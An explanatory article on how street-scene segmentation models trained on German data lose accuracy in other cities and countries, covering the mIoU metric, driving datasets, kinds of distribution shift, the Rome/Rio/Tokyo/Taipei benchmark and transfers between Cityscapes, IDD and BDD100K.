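# How segmentation models for driving lose accuracy in cities and countries they were not trained on

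## What segmentation models do and how a loss of accuracy in a new place is measured

Semantic segmentation is the computer vision task of assigning every pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list, such as road, sidewalk, car, person or sky. The output is an image of the same size in which each pixel has a class instead of a colour. Two cars parked side by side appear as a single patch of "car". Telling them apart is a separate task (instance segmentation), and so is drawing a box around each object (object detection).

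Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use segmentation because a rectangular box can't accurately outline much of what matters on a street. The software that steers the car needs the boundary between the road and the sidewalk, and the pixels that belong to a person stepping off the kerb.

Researchers train these models on images from particular places, often German cities. A model that is accurate on German streets may be noticeably less accurate in Hyderabad or Taipei. This loss is hard to measure because two sets of street images almost always differ in more than location.

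### Training on labelled images

A segmentation model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each pixel it outputs a score for every class, and a standard formula turns those scores into probabilities. During training, a program compares the probabilities with labels that people drew by hand. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a penalty of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this over thousands of images.

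Few segmentation networks are trained from scratch. *The Mapillary Vistas Dataset for Semantic Understanding of Street Scenes* (Neuhold, Ollmann and colleagues, 2017) describes the common method, which is to take a network that already classifies whole photographs, change its final layers so that it outputs a map of classes, and continue training it on street scenes.

This training procedure does not distinguish what is true of streets in general from what is true only of German streets. If a kerb marks the edge of the road in nearly every training image, relying on kerbs lowers the penalty, so the network will learn to rely on them.

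The obvious remedy is to label images from every city where the car will drive, but labelling is slow. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) reports more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) reports 3.3 hours per image for scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Even careful labels contain some noise. When two annotators independently labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images, they agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% when pixels that either annotator had marked as unclear were excluded.

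### Pixel accuracy, IoU and mIoU

The simplest score is pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels that the model labels correctly. It is a poor measure for street scenes because road, buildings and sky fill most of the image.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 pixels, 900 are road and 100 are motorcycle. A model labels all the road pixels correctly but labels 70 of the motorcycle pixels as road. Its pixel accuracy is 93%, because 930 pixels are correct, even though it missed most of the motorcycle.

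Intersection over union (IoU) catches this. For one class, it divides the correctly labelled pixels by all the pixels that either the model or the ground truth (the human labels) gives to that class:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here TP (true positives) is the number of pixels of the class that the model labels correctly, FP (false positives) is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN (false negatives) is the number of pixels of the class that it misses. The IoU for motorcycle is 30 / (30 + 0 + 70), or 30%, and the IoU for road is 900 / (900 + 70 + 0), or about 93%. The mean IoU (mIoU), which weights the classes equally, is about 61%.

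IoU also depends on which class the model mislabels. If the model had found the whole motorcycle and wrongly labelled 70 road pixels as motorcycle, pixel accuracy would still be 93%, but motorcycle IoU would be 59% and mIoU about 76%.

Because mIoU counts every class equally, a poor score on one rare class can lower it noticeably. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports a network trained on American street images that scored 94.3% on road, 90.2% on car and exactly 0% on train. Its mIoU over 19 classes was 56.9%. Without the train class, the same output would score about 60%.

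Training instead favors the common classes. Each pixel adds its own penalty, so common classes make up most of the total, and the network can neglect rare ones without increasing it much. Neuhold and colleagues countered this by sampling images with rare classes more often and by putting more weight on the pixels with the largest penalties. The mIoU of their baseline network rose from 41.1% to 47.7% on the same validation images. Since training choices alone can change mIoU by more than six points, they may explain part of the difference when two studies with different models report different drops in accuracy between the same two places.

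### Six datasets

Cityscapes is the usual starting point. Cordts and colleagues drove through 50 cities, most of them in Germany and the rest in neighbouring countries, with a stereo camera behind the windshield. They filmed in spring, summer and autumn and avoided heavy rain and snow. They labelled 5,000 images in fine detail and another 20,000 coarsely. The Cityscapes benchmark scores models on 19 classes, and many later datasets reuse that list.

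BDD100K contains dashboard-camera videos that tens of thousands of drivers uploaded from New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other regions of the United States, and 10,000 of its images have pixel labels. The full video collection is split about evenly between day and night, but Sakaridis and colleagues count only 345 night images among the 10,000 labelled images, and they judge the labels for night and bad weather to be unreliable.

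*IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) describes the India Driving Dataset, which has 10,004 labelled images filmed in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad with one camera of a forward-facing stereo pair. Its 34 classes include several that Cityscapes lacks, such as auto-rickshaw (a three-wheeled taxi), billboard and animal.

Mapillary Vistas has the widest geographic coverage, with 25,000 images from six continents, labelled using 66 classes. The images come from a public photo-sharing service, so the cameras range from phones and tablets to action cameras and professional rigs.

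nuScenes covers Boston and Singapore. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, used two electric cars of the same model, each with six cameras in the same positions. They drew three-dimensional boxes around the objects in 40,000 sampled moments, but they did not label the pixels of the images. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, describe two extensions that keep the same class definitions. One labels the individual points from the cars' laser scanners (lidar). The other, nuImages, is a separate set of 93,000 images with segmentation masks.

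The ACDC dataset covers differences in weather and lighting more than differences in place. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded it in Switzerland with a GoPro camera and labelled 4,006 images with the 19 Cityscapes classes. The images are split almost equally among fog, night, rain and snow, and each is paired with an image of the same spot taken by day in clear weather.

### Location shift and dataset shift

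When a model trained on Cityscapes does badly on IDD, only part of the loss in accuracy comes from the move to India. Location shift is the difference between training and test images that comes from the place's streets, vehicles, signs, buildings and people. Dataset shift covers everything that changes between two datasets, including location shift, weather, time of day, camera and labelling rules.

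Light can move a score without any change of country. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on 500 Cityscapes images and tested it on different slices of their test set. When they sliced by region or by size of city, the scores varied by less than 1.5 points. Images from the end of the year, however, scored 3.8 points above the full test set, and images from cold days 4.5 points above it. Their explanation is the softer light under cloudy autumn skies. Within this mostly German dataset, then, the season made more difference than the region. (German regions resemble one another far more than Germany resembles India, so this is no evidence that location is unimportant.)

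Differences between cameras can also lower accuracy, and they are sometimes mistaken for differences between places. Varma and colleagues point out that BDD100K's dashboard cameras pick up reflections and raindrops on the windshield. Cordts and colleagues noticed that CamVid, an older dataset from Cambridge, shows more sky because its camera had a taller field of view. The nuScenes team cropped the top 300 of 1,200 pixel rows from every image. The amount of sky in a city's images therefore depends partly on the camera and the cropping.

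Low resolution limits a segmentation model's score even if the model makes no mistakes. Neuhold and colleagues shrank the human labels, enlarged them again and scored the result against the originals. The score was 92.9% at an eighth of the original width and height, and 77.8% at a thirty-second, because shrinking the labels had removed fine detail.

Labelling rules are the least visible of these differences. Mapillary's *Upgrading to Vistas 2.0* (2021) describes a revision that labels the same 25,000 images with almost twice as many categories, which changes the task without changing the places shown. Labelling choices can have a large effect on a score. On IDD, one of Varma and colleagues' networks reached 85.9% mIoU with the labels grouped into seven broad classes and 66.6% with 26 finer ones.

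Two datasets sometimes define the same class differently. IDD separates road from the flat ground beside it where a car could drive but not safely, and Cityscapes does not. If a model trained on Cityscapes labels a muddy verge in an IDD image as road, the cause may be a real mistake about the scene or only the difference in labelling rules. Varma and colleagues reduced this problem by having their annotators relabel Cityscapes images, showing them where they differed from the official labels, and repeating the exercise until agreement passed 95%, which is close to the rate at which the Cityscapes annotators agreed with one another.

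Differences in place and differences in conditions, such as weather, partly overlap. Dust and smog are part of how an Indian street looks, and Singapore has no snow. Researchers usually count these as conditions because they vary from day to day in one spot while the buildings do not. This is reasonable, but an experiment that removed every climatic difference between two cities would understate the change a car faces when it moves from one to the other.

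### Context, design and prior shift

*GeoNet* (Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, 2023) distinguishes three of the ways a change of place can itself affect a model. It studies image classification (one label for a whole picture) using photographs from the United States and Asia, but its analysis also applies fairly well to street scenes.

Call an image x and its label y. Kalluri and colleagues divide the image into a foreground f, the object that the label refers to, and a background b, which is everything else. They assume that, once the class is known, the foreground and background vary independently. The probability of meeting a given image with a given label is then a product of three terms:

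P(x, y) = P(b | y) · P(f | y) · P(y)

Any of the three can differ between the source (the places where the training images were taken, subscript s) and the target (the places where the test images were taken, subscript t).

Context shift is a change in the surroundings of a class, written P_s(b | y) ≠ P_t(b | y). In Cityscapes, a road usually has a sidewalk or a barrier on both sides. Indian roads often fade into mud at the edges, and pedestrians cross anywhere along them. Varma and colleagues looked at the output of a model with 70% mIoU on Cityscapes and found that it often labelled the flat ground next to Indian roads as road, whether or not it was safe to drive on.

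Design shift is a change in how an object itself looks, written P_s(f | y) ≠ P_t(f | y). Traffic signs are the clearest example. Yu and colleagues show images in which a model trained on Cityscapes fails to recognise American signs, although a sign on a pole by the road is much the same object in both places.

Prior shift is a change in how common each class is, P_s(y) ≠ P_t(y). Motorcycles are far more common on Indian streets than on German ones. For most vehicle classes, IDD has five to ten times as many labelled pixels as Cityscapes, and its larger number of images accounts for only a factor of two.

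Prior shift can change IoU even when the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model finds 80% of motorcycle pixels everywhere and wrongly labels 1% of all other pixels as motorcycle. In a city where 10 pixels in 1,000 are motorcycle, it gets 8 right, misses 2 and adds about 10 false ones, for an IoU of 40%. In a city where 100 in 1,000 are motorcycle, it gets 80 right, misses 20 and adds 9 false ones, for an IoU of 73%. The second score is higher only because motorcycles are more common there, so the false positives are fewer relative to the true motorcycle pixels.

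Kalluri and colleagues tried to measure how much of the loss came from prior shift. A network trained on American images lost 20.1 points of accuracy on Asian images in their scene-recognition benchmark and 19.4 points in their object benchmark. With a balanced version of the data, which had a similar number of images in every class, the losses shrank to 12.9 and 15.4 points. That leaves context and design to account for most of the loss. The comparison is a little rough because balancing also removed about a quarter of the classes.

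Street scenes are harder to balance because changing one class changes the others. An image with more motorcycles, for example, also has more riders and less visible road. What counts as foreground or background also changes from pixel to pixel. The road is context for the motorcycle, but it is also a class to be scored. For segmentation, the three terms are more useful for explaining errors than as quantities to add up.

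This measurement misses some geographic differences when the two places' datasets have different lists of classes. A model trained on Cityscapes has no "auto-rickshaw" class, so it must label every auto-rickshaw as something else. Varma and colleagues handled this by scoring only the 16 classes common to the datasets they compared. That makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out some of the most distinctive features of Indian traffic.

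### The raw drop and the gap to the ceiling

Two common measures of the loss can give very different results. The raw drop is the model's score on source test images minus its score on target images. The gap to the ceiling compares two models on the same target images. It is the score of a comparable model trained on labelled target images, called the target-trained ceiling, minus the score of the source-trained model.

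Some invented mIoU scores show why the choice matters:

| | Harder target | Easier target |
|---|---|---|
| Source-trained model on source test images | 75 | 75 |
| Source-trained model on target images | 50 | 65 |
| Target-trained ceiling | 60 | 85 |
| Raw drop | 25 | 10 |
| Gap to the ceiling | 10 | 20 |

In the first column, the model loses 25 points. Only 10 of these are a penalty for having trained somewhere else. The other 15 are lost because the target is harder for every model, perhaps because the streets are crowded or the camera is poor, and even a model trained on local data scores only 60 there. In the second column, the model loses only 10 points, but the penalty is 20, because the target is easier and a model trained on local data scores 20 points higher there than the source-trained model.

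The GeoNet results are a real example of this. The raw drop from moving to Asia is nearly the same for scenes (20.1 points) and objects (19.4 points). But the ceiling on the Asian images is 49.6% for scenes and 60.4% for objects, so the gap is much larger for objects (23.4 points) than for scenes (13.4 points).

Driving datasets differ in difficulty too. Varma and colleagues trained one type of network on each dataset separately and tested it on images from that same dataset. It scored 76% on Cityscapes and 60% on BDD100K. They attribute the lower score on BDD100K, which is American, to night scenes and to the dashboard cameras. The night scenes can't explain much if Sakaridis and colleagues are right that they make up about 3% of the pixel-labelled images. The cameras seem a more likely cause, and the label errors may well contribute. When a model trained on German images scores poorly on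 BDD100K, then, the low score is partly due to problems that American training data would not have solved.

The ceiling is not a true maximum, because it rises with the number of labelled target images. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore report separate ceilings for 100, 200 and 1,600 labels. Differences in labelling rules also affect the comparison, since a model trained on the target learns the target's rules, while a model trained on the source loses points for following the old ones. The gap between the two models therefore accounts for the general difficulty of the target, but it still combines the effect of location with those of cameras, conditions and labels.

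Kalluri and colleagues measure how well a method closes the gap by dividing the improvement it brings by the original gap. If a method lifts the model in the first column from 50 to 54, it has closed 4 points of a 10-point gap, or 40%.

### What would isolate location

An experiment that measured location shift alone would need the same camera in both places, with the same lens, mounting, resolution and image processing. Annotators would have to follow the same rules and class list, and the two sets of images would need to match in weather, season and time of day. The network, the training procedure and the number of labelled images would also have to be the same. Each place would need its own ceiling, which is the accuracy of a model trained and tested there.

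The measured drop also depends on how the source test images were chosen. Cordts and colleagues kept each city wholly within the training, validation or test set, so a Cityscapes model's home score already comes from cities it has never seen. Varma and colleagues split IDD by drive, with all the drives in and around the same two cities. An IDD model's home score therefore comes from the same area it was trained on, which raises the score and makes any raw drop look bigger.

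Existing datasets rarely meet these conditions. ACDC keeps the location fixed while the weather changes, and its camera was in front of the windshield for the clear-weather and night images but behind it for fog, rain and snow. nuScenes comes closest on hardware and labels, with the same cameras and class definitions in Boston and Singapore. An experimenter would still have to match the two cities for rain and night, which appear in 19.4% and 11.6% of the sampled moments across the whole dataset. With only one training city and one test city, a poor result in Singapore might be due as much to Boston's peculiarities as to the general difficulty of driving somewhere new.

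## From German cities to Rome, Rio, Tokyo and Taipei

*No More Discrimination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2017) was an early paper to measure how much accuracy a segmentation model loses on other continents. A network trained on Cityscapes was tested on street images from Rome, Rio de Janeiro, Tokyo and Taipei, and its mIoU was 25 to 30 points lower there than on Cityscapes. Later papers have used the same four cities to test newer networks, so readers can check how much of that drop depended on the network.

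### Street View images with 13 classes

Chen and colleagues downloaded their images from Google Street View, picking locations at random within each city. Street View keeps older photographs of many places, so they could also collect 1,600 unlabelled image pairs per city, each showing one location at two different times. Fifteen image-processing experts labelled 100 images per city for testing.

The labels use 13 classes. Six cover people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus), and the rest are road, sidewalk, building, vegetation, sky, traffic sign and traffic light. A Cityscapes model predicts 19 classes, including some that the new labels lack. *Shallow Features Guide Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation at Class Boundaries* (2021) describes the usual solution, which is to merge pole, fence and wall into building, truck into car, and terrain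 into vegetation. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) calls this the standard protocol for the dataset. Train is the only Cityscapes class left without a match.

The model was a dilated fully convolutional network (FCN) built on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers. An FCN applies the same small filters all over an image and outputs a map of classes. Dilation spreads out the points each filter takes as input, so the filter covers a wider area without more weights.

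### The drop of 25 to 30 points

The network scored 64.6% mIoU on Cityscapes, 39.2% in Tokyo, 38.5% in Rio, 38.2% in Rome and 35.1% in Taipei. Chen and colleagues give no class-by-class scores for Cityscapes, but Hoffman, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *FCNs in the Wild*, do so for the same type of network. Setting the two side by side shows where the accuracy went (IoU in %):

| Class | Cityscapes | Rome | Rio | Tokyo | Taipei |
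|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 96.2 | 77.7 | 69.0 | 81.2 | 77.2 |
| Building | 88.4 | 83.5 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.0 |
| Car | 90.5 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| Person | 74.8 | 21.6 | 38.2 | 39.3 | 10.9 |
| Traffic sign | 68.7 | 10.7 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Motorcycle | 45.2 | 6.1 | 11.5 | 1.6 | 15.3 |

The network still found most of the road and the buildings, but it missed nearly all the traffic signs in every city and most of the people in Taipei.

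The 64.6% is almost certainly an average over 19 classes, while the scores for the four cities are averages over 13, so they aren't directly comparable. Hoffman and colleagues report 64.0% on Cityscapes with 19 classes, and their scores on the 13 shared classes average about 72.7%. *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (Tsai, Hung and colleagues, 2018) lists both averages for a VGG-16 network trained on Cityscapes, 64.6% with 19 classes and 73.8% with 13. The six omitted classes, such as wall, fence and train, are mostly hard ones, so leaving them out raises the Cityscapes score by about 9 points. Measured from 73.8%, the raw drop is 35 to 39 points, not 25 to 30.

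Cityscapes puts Frankfurt in its validation set, together with Lindau and Münster, although Chen and colleagues label the home score "Frankfurt" and describe Frankfurt as the city the network was trained on. The drop of 35 to 39 points therefore comes on top of any loss from moving to an unfamiliar German city.

Some of the accuracy loss may come from differences in cameras and labelling rather than location. Street View cars carry their cameras above the roof, while the Cityscapes camera sat behind a windshield. Chen and colleagues give the size of their images as 647 by 1,280 pixels, against 1,024 by 2,048 for Cityscapes. The lower resolution would make distant signs and people harder to recognise, but *Self-training via Metric Learning for Source-Free Domain Adaptation of Semantic Segmentation* (2022) gives the labelled test images a size of 2,048 pixels. Different people also labelled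 the two datasets, and Chen and colleagues report no check of whether their annotators drew the classes as the Cityscapes annotators did.

These differences are about the same for all four cities, and so is most of the drop in accuracy. Rome and Tokyo look very different from each other, yet their scores are one point apart. This suggests that something common to the whole dataset, such as the camera or the labelling, accounts for a good part of the loss. However, each city could also differ from Germany in its own way and happen to lower accuracy by about the same amount. The dataset has no Street View images of a German city labelled by the same people, which would have settled much of this question.

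### A ceiling from 90 images

Chen and colleagues also measured how accurate the Cityscapes network became when fine-tuned on local labels. They divided each city's 100 labelled images into ten groups, continued training the network on nine of the groups for 2,000 steps, and tested it on the tenth. They did this ten times, with a different test group each time. The fine-tuned networks averaged 43.8% in Rome, 48.3% in Tokyo, 49.1% in Rio and 46.4% in Taipei.

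The gap to this ceiling is 5.6 points in Rome, 9.1 in Tokyo, 10.6 in Rio and 11.3 in Taipei, less than a third of the corrected raw drop in each city. Training in a different place may therefore explain less than a third of the loss, with the rest coming from images that are hard for any model.

That conclusion would be premature, because 90 images set a very low ceiling compared with the 2,975 training images in Cityscapes. With the paper's batch size of 16, 2,000 steps would take the network through the same 90 images about 350 times, which encourages it to memorise them. Rare classes lose the most accuracy. In Rome the IoU for buses fell from 30.4% before fine-tuning to 10.6% after it, and in Rio the score for traffic lights fell from 4.7% to zero. A network trained on thousands of labelled images of Rome would be unlikely to do worse on Roman buses than one that had never seen the city.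 Testing on ten images at a time probably also adds noise, since a group of ten may contain almost no pixels of a rare class.

So the gap is best treated as at least 6 to 11 points. A ceiling based on as many images as Cityscapes has would be higher, perhaps much higher, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

Fine-tuning raised motorcycle IoU from 6.1% to 38.3% in Rome, from 11.5% to 37.3% in Rio and from 15.3% to 47.8% in Taipei. The network could evidently recognise these motorcycles after training on a few dozen local images, so it had lacked examples, or perhaps the local annotators' definition of a motorcycle. Traffic sign IoU stayed below 20% in all four cities even with local labels. Low resolution, the shortage of training images or the network itself seems a likelier cause than unfamiliar sign designs.

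### Does the loss grow with distance?

Chen and colleagues saw a trend in their four scores, with the network losing more accuracy the farther a city was from Frankfurt. They took this as a sign that cultural differences in how cities look have a dramatic effect on accuracy.

Their own numbers don't fit the trend. Rome is about 960 km from Frankfurt, and the other three cities are all between 9,300 and 9,600 km away. Yet Rome scored below both Tokyo and Rio, and Rio, the farthest of the four, came second. The test is also weak. Because three of the cities are at nearly the same distance, it only compares one near city with three far ones, which could not establish a trend even if Rome had come first.

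Other comparisons give a little more support to the idea that accuracy falls with distance. The gap to the ceiling is smallest in Rome, although the collapse in accuracy on buses accounts for 1.5 points of the difference. The newer network that Tsai and colleagues trained on Cityscapes also scored highest in Rome, with 50.9% against 46.5% to 48.2% in the other three cities. A European city may well be somewhat easier for a model trained in and around Germany. But among the three distant cities, neither measure gets steadily worse with distance.

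As an example of cultural difference, Chen and colleagues point to Taipei, where shop signs cover the buildings and scooters fill the road. The class scores don't show that either feature caused particular difficulty. Taipei had the best motorcycle score of the four cities, and its building score was higher than Tokyo's. Prior shift probably raises the motorcycle score, since scooters are so common there. Taipei scored furthest below Rome on vegetation (60.3% against 78.9%), cars (54.9% against 67.2%) and people (10.9% against 21.6%). Scooters may still have contributed to these losses, for example if the network labelled their riders as pedestrians, but the paper has no table showing which classes the network confused.

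### Adapting the network without labels

The measurement was preliminary to the paper's main subject, a three-part domain adaptation method that uses only unlabelled images of the new city.

The early layers of the network, called the feature extractor, turn an image into a coarse grid. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that summarise one region of the image. The last layers use these features to assign classes. If regions of Taipei produce features unlike any from Cityscapes, the last layers have to classify features they never trained on. The method therefore tries to make the features from Cityscapes and Taipei indistinguishable.

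Global alignment does this for all the cells together, with a technique from Hoffman and colleagues. A small additional network, the discriminator, receives the features of one cell and outputs p, the probability that the cell comes from the source (Cityscapes). Training alternates between two steps. One adjusts the discriminator to minimise

L_D = − Σ_source log p − Σ_target log(1 − p)

The other adjusts the feature extractor to minimise the same formula with source and target exchanged:

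L_Dinv = − Σ_source log(1 − p) − Σ_target log p

If the discriminator gives a cell from Taipei a p of 0.1, it is nearly right, so its own penalty is only about 0.1 (the negative logarithm of 0.9). The feature extractor's penalty for that cell is 2.3, and training changes the features so that the discriminator classifies them less accurately. The network also continues to train on labelled Cityscapes images. Otherwise, the extractor could satisfy the formula by giving every cell the same features, which would be useless for segmentation.

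Global alignment can match the overall mix of features while pairing the wrong things, such as scooters in Taipei with bicycles in Germany. Class-wise alignment therefore adds a separate discriminator for each class. For Cityscapes images, the human labels determine how much each cell counts towards each class. The target images have no labels, so the method uses the network's own predicted probabilities, averaged over the pixels in the cell, as soft pseudo-labels. A cell predicted to be 70% road and 30% sidewalk counts mainly towards the road discriminator and less towards the sidewalk discriminator. Hoffman and colleagues had instead pushed each class to fill about as much of a target image as it did in the source images. Chen and colleagues objected that class proportions differ between cities, the prior shift described earlier.

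Pseudo-labels contain the network's mistakes, and the paired photographs help to correct some of them because buildings are still there a year later, when a bus has usually gone. One program finds matching points in the two photographs of a location, and another divides the image into small patches of similar colour. If a patch contains more than three matched points, the method treats it as static, sets the probabilities of all movable classes in it to zero, and scales up the others so that they sum to one. For example, a pixel that the network rated 40% building, 20% traffic sign and 40% bus would become 67% building, 33% traffic sign and 0% bus.

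Global alignment raised mIoU by an average of 2.6 points over the four cities, and class-wise alignment added another 0.9. The static objects added between 0.2 points, in Tokyo, and 1.1, in Rio. The full method reached 42.9% in Rome, 42.5% in Rio, 42.8% in Tokyo and 39.6% in Taipei, an average gain of about 4 points. It closed around 40% of the gap to the ceiling in Rio, Tokyo and Taipei and over 80% in Rome, though these shares would be smaller if the ceiling were higher.

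The alignment raised the score for motorcycles in all four cities but lowered the score for sky by 11 points in both Rio and Tokyo. Fine-tuning on real labels had raised the sky score in both cities, so the alignment moved the network in the wrong direction for that class.

The 4-point gain may also have little to do with geography. Hoffman and colleagues applied their version of the method within Cityscapes, adapting from the training cities to the validation cities, and mIoU rose from 64.0% to 67.8%. That gain is nearly the same, even though the cities differ far less. They attribute it mainly to more consistent labelling inside each object. Part of the gain in Rome and Taipei may likewise be a general improvement that this kind of extra training brings anywhere. Chen and colleagues do not report a control network trained for the same number of extra steps on Cityscapes alone, which would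 have helped to separate this general improvement from any gain specific to the new cities.

### Newer networks on the same four cities

Changing the network raised scores more than the adaptation method did. Tsai and colleagues used DeepLab-v2, a segmentation design that also uses dilated filters, built on ResNet-101, a 101-layer classifier. Trained on Cityscapes and applied without adaptation, it scored 50.9% in Rome, 48.2% in Rio, 47.7% in Tokyo and 46.5% in Taipei, 8 to 13 points higher than the 2017 network.

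The newer network was no better on Cityscapes itself, where it scored 71.7% on the 13 classes and the older type scored 73.8%. The average raw drop therefore shrank from about 36 points to about 23 on the same test images. More than a third of the original drop depended on which network was used and how it was trained. The comparison is slightly rough because both Cityscapes scores omit the extra classes instead of merging them, but that cannot explain a 13-point difference.

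Scores improved for several classes whose low accuracy had seemed to be due to geography. In Rome the IoU for traffic signs rose from 10.7% to 41.9%, four times what the older network achieved after fine-tuning on Roman images. In Taipei the IoU for motorcycles rose from 15.3% to 44.4% without any labelled images of Taiwanese scooters. Traffic lights still scored below 15% in every city, and the score for people in Taipei was only 17.6%.

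Source-only scores have barely changed since. *Road Scenes Segmentation Across Different Domains by Disentangling Latent Representations* (Barbato, Michieli and colleagues, 2021) lists 51.0% for Rome, 48.9% for Rio, 47.8% for Tokyo and 46.3% for Taipei. These scores are 7 points above the 2017 fine-tuned ceiling in Rome and within half a point of it in the other cities, so the 2017 figures no longer work as an upper limit. None of the later papers described here gives a fine-tuned ceiling for ResNet-101, so the gap for these newer networks is unknown.

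Papers often copy the baseline from earlier work, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Barbato and colleagues took their source-only row from an earlier paper. *Semantic Distribution-aware Contrastive Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2021) reprints the row from Tsai and colleagues.

Adaptation methods have changed more. Tsai and colleagues applied the discriminator to the predicted class map instead of the features, reasoning that street layouts are similar even where appearances differ. This gained 2.2 to 3.4 points. When they aligned features instead, much as the 2017 method had, the stronger network gained only 0.6 points on average. Barbato and colleagues pull the features of each class into a tight cluster and push the clusters of different classes apart. Li and colleagues have a similar aim but describe each class by the mean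 and spread of its features, so that features within a class can still vary.

*TransAdapt* (Das, Borse and colleagues, 2023) reports the most recent of these results. It studies a harder situation, in which images of the new city arrive one at a time and the original training images are no longer available. For each image, the method makes one small adjustment to the network, which rewards predictions that stay the same when the image is turned grey or blurred and that move with the image when it is rotated or cropped. This raised scores by 0.4 to 1.5 points. Combined with an added module, trained in advance on Cityscapes to correct the network's output, the method scored 51.7% in Rome, 49.7% in Rio, 47.9% in Tokyo and 47.7% in Taipei.

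| mIoU (%) | Rome | Rio | Tokyo | Taipei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, source-only | 38.2 | 38.5 | 39.2 | 35.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, adapted | 42.9 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 39.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, fine-tuned on 90 images | 43.8 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| Tsai and colleagues, source-only | 50.9 | 48.2 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| Tsai and colleagues, adapted | 53.8 | 51.6 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Barbato and colleagues, adapted | 56.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
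| Li and colleagues, adapted | 54.9 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 53.6 |
| Das and colleagues, source-only | 50.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| Das and colleagues, adapted one image at a time | 50.8 | 50.4 | 48.2 | 45.9 |

Li and colleagues report the highest scores in Rio, Tokyo and Taipei, but their Tokyo score looks doubtful. It includes 47.4% for buses, where no other method in their table exceeds 20.8%, and 58.3% for motorcycles, where the next best is 29.3%. Class by class, the row resembles their own Taipei result much more than any other method's Tokyo result, so the two cities may have been mixed up. Excluding that row, the best Tokyo score in their table is 51.3%. Part of their average gain of 6.4 points over the source-only network also comes from better training on the source. In their tests with computer-generated training images, an extra penalty term on the labelled source images raised the source-only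 score by about 2 points before any adaptation.

Differences of a point or two between methods mean little on this benchmark. Each city has only 100 test images, and because mIoU is an average over 13 classes, a 13-point change on one rare class moves it by a point. Barbato and colleagues also note that the strongest competing method changes from city to city. The gap with Cityscapes is more consistent. Six years after the first measurement, networks of the same ResNet-101 type still scored around 20 points lower in these four cities than on Cityscapes, even after most forms of adaptation.

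## Training and testing across Germany, India and the United States

The four-city experiment had a weak ceiling because it used only 90 labelled images per city. IDD contains thousands of labelled images of Indian streets, so Varma and colleagues could set a much more reliable one. They trained separate versions of a 38-layer dilated residual network (DRN-D-38) on Cityscapes, BDD100K and IDD. They then tested the Cityscapes and BDD100K versions on IDD, and the IDD version on Cityscapes and BDD100K. Each score is an average over the 16 shared classes.

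### Four transfers with one network

| Trained on → tested on (mIoU, %) | Home score | Score on target | Target-trained ceiling | Raw drop | Gap to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes → IDD | 76 | 34 | 70 | 42 | 36 |
| IDD → Cityscapes | 70 | 49 | 76 | 21 | 27 |
| BDD100K → IDD | 60 | 32 | 70 | 28 | 38 |
| IDD → BDD100K | 70 | 44 | 60 | 26 | 16 |

(The published table calls IDD "DS" in two rows and "ID" in the others, but the caption makes clear that both mean IDD.)

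The Cityscapes model scored 34% on Indian streets, while the same network reached 70% after training there. This 36-point gap accounts for most of the 42-point raw drop. In Rome, Rio, Tokyo and Taipei, the gap was less than a third of the corrected raw drop, so the Indian result adds to the suspicion that the ceilings for those cities, which were based on 90 images, were too low.

The IDD ceiling comes from training on 6,993 images, by the count in *Seamless Scene Segmentation* (2019). It is probably low, because DRN-D-38 scored 66.6% on IDD's own list of 26 classes, while the best entries in a competition on the dataset reached 74%. The 34% score also depends on the network, since later models trained on Cityscapes score much higher on IDD.

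The Indian-trained model lost less accuracy when tested abroad, but how much less depends on the measure. For any two datasets, the two raw drops and the two gaps add up to the same total, because both sums equal the home scores minus the transfer scores. For Cityscapes and IDD, that total is 76 + 70 − 34 − 49 = 63 points. The model from the easier dataset accounts for more of the total in raw drops than in gaps. The Cityscapes model loses more than the IDD model by either measure. Between BDD100K and IDD, the raw drops are almost equal, at 28 points for the BDD100K model and 26 for the IDD model, but the gaps are 38 and 16.

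### Five scores of zero

The BDD100K model's score on IDD looks doubtful because the model scored 0% on five classes: sidewalk, wall, fence, traffic sign and traffic light. The table rounds to whole percentages, so each unrounded score was below 0.5%.

The differences between American and Indian streets are probably too small to explain the US-trained model's low scores in India. The Cityscapes model scored 22% on Indian sidewalks, 19% on Indian traffic signs and 8% on Indian traffic lights. When Yu and colleagues tested a BDD100K-trained DRN-D-38 on Cityscapes, it scored 60% on sidewalks, 41% on signs and 36% on lights. If street differences were the explanation, a network that can find signs in Germany would have to miss practically every sign in India.

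A label mismatch could produce zeros like these. A network outputs class numbers, and a researcher who tests it on another dataset needs a table to translate them into that dataset's classes. *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* (2021) describes such hand-made tables, in which any output without a counterpart counts as "void". If the entry for traffic signs is missing or wrong, no pixel can count as a correctly labelled sign, so the sign IoU is zero however good the output is.

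This kind of mistake could happen with IDD. AutoNUE's public code, which accompanies the dataset, creates training masks with one numbering of the classes, while an evaluation script in a copy of that code expects another. But a numbering error that affected every class would also have ruined the scores for road and sky, and the BDD100K model scored 83% and 94% on them. If there was a mistake, it must have been limited to a few classes.

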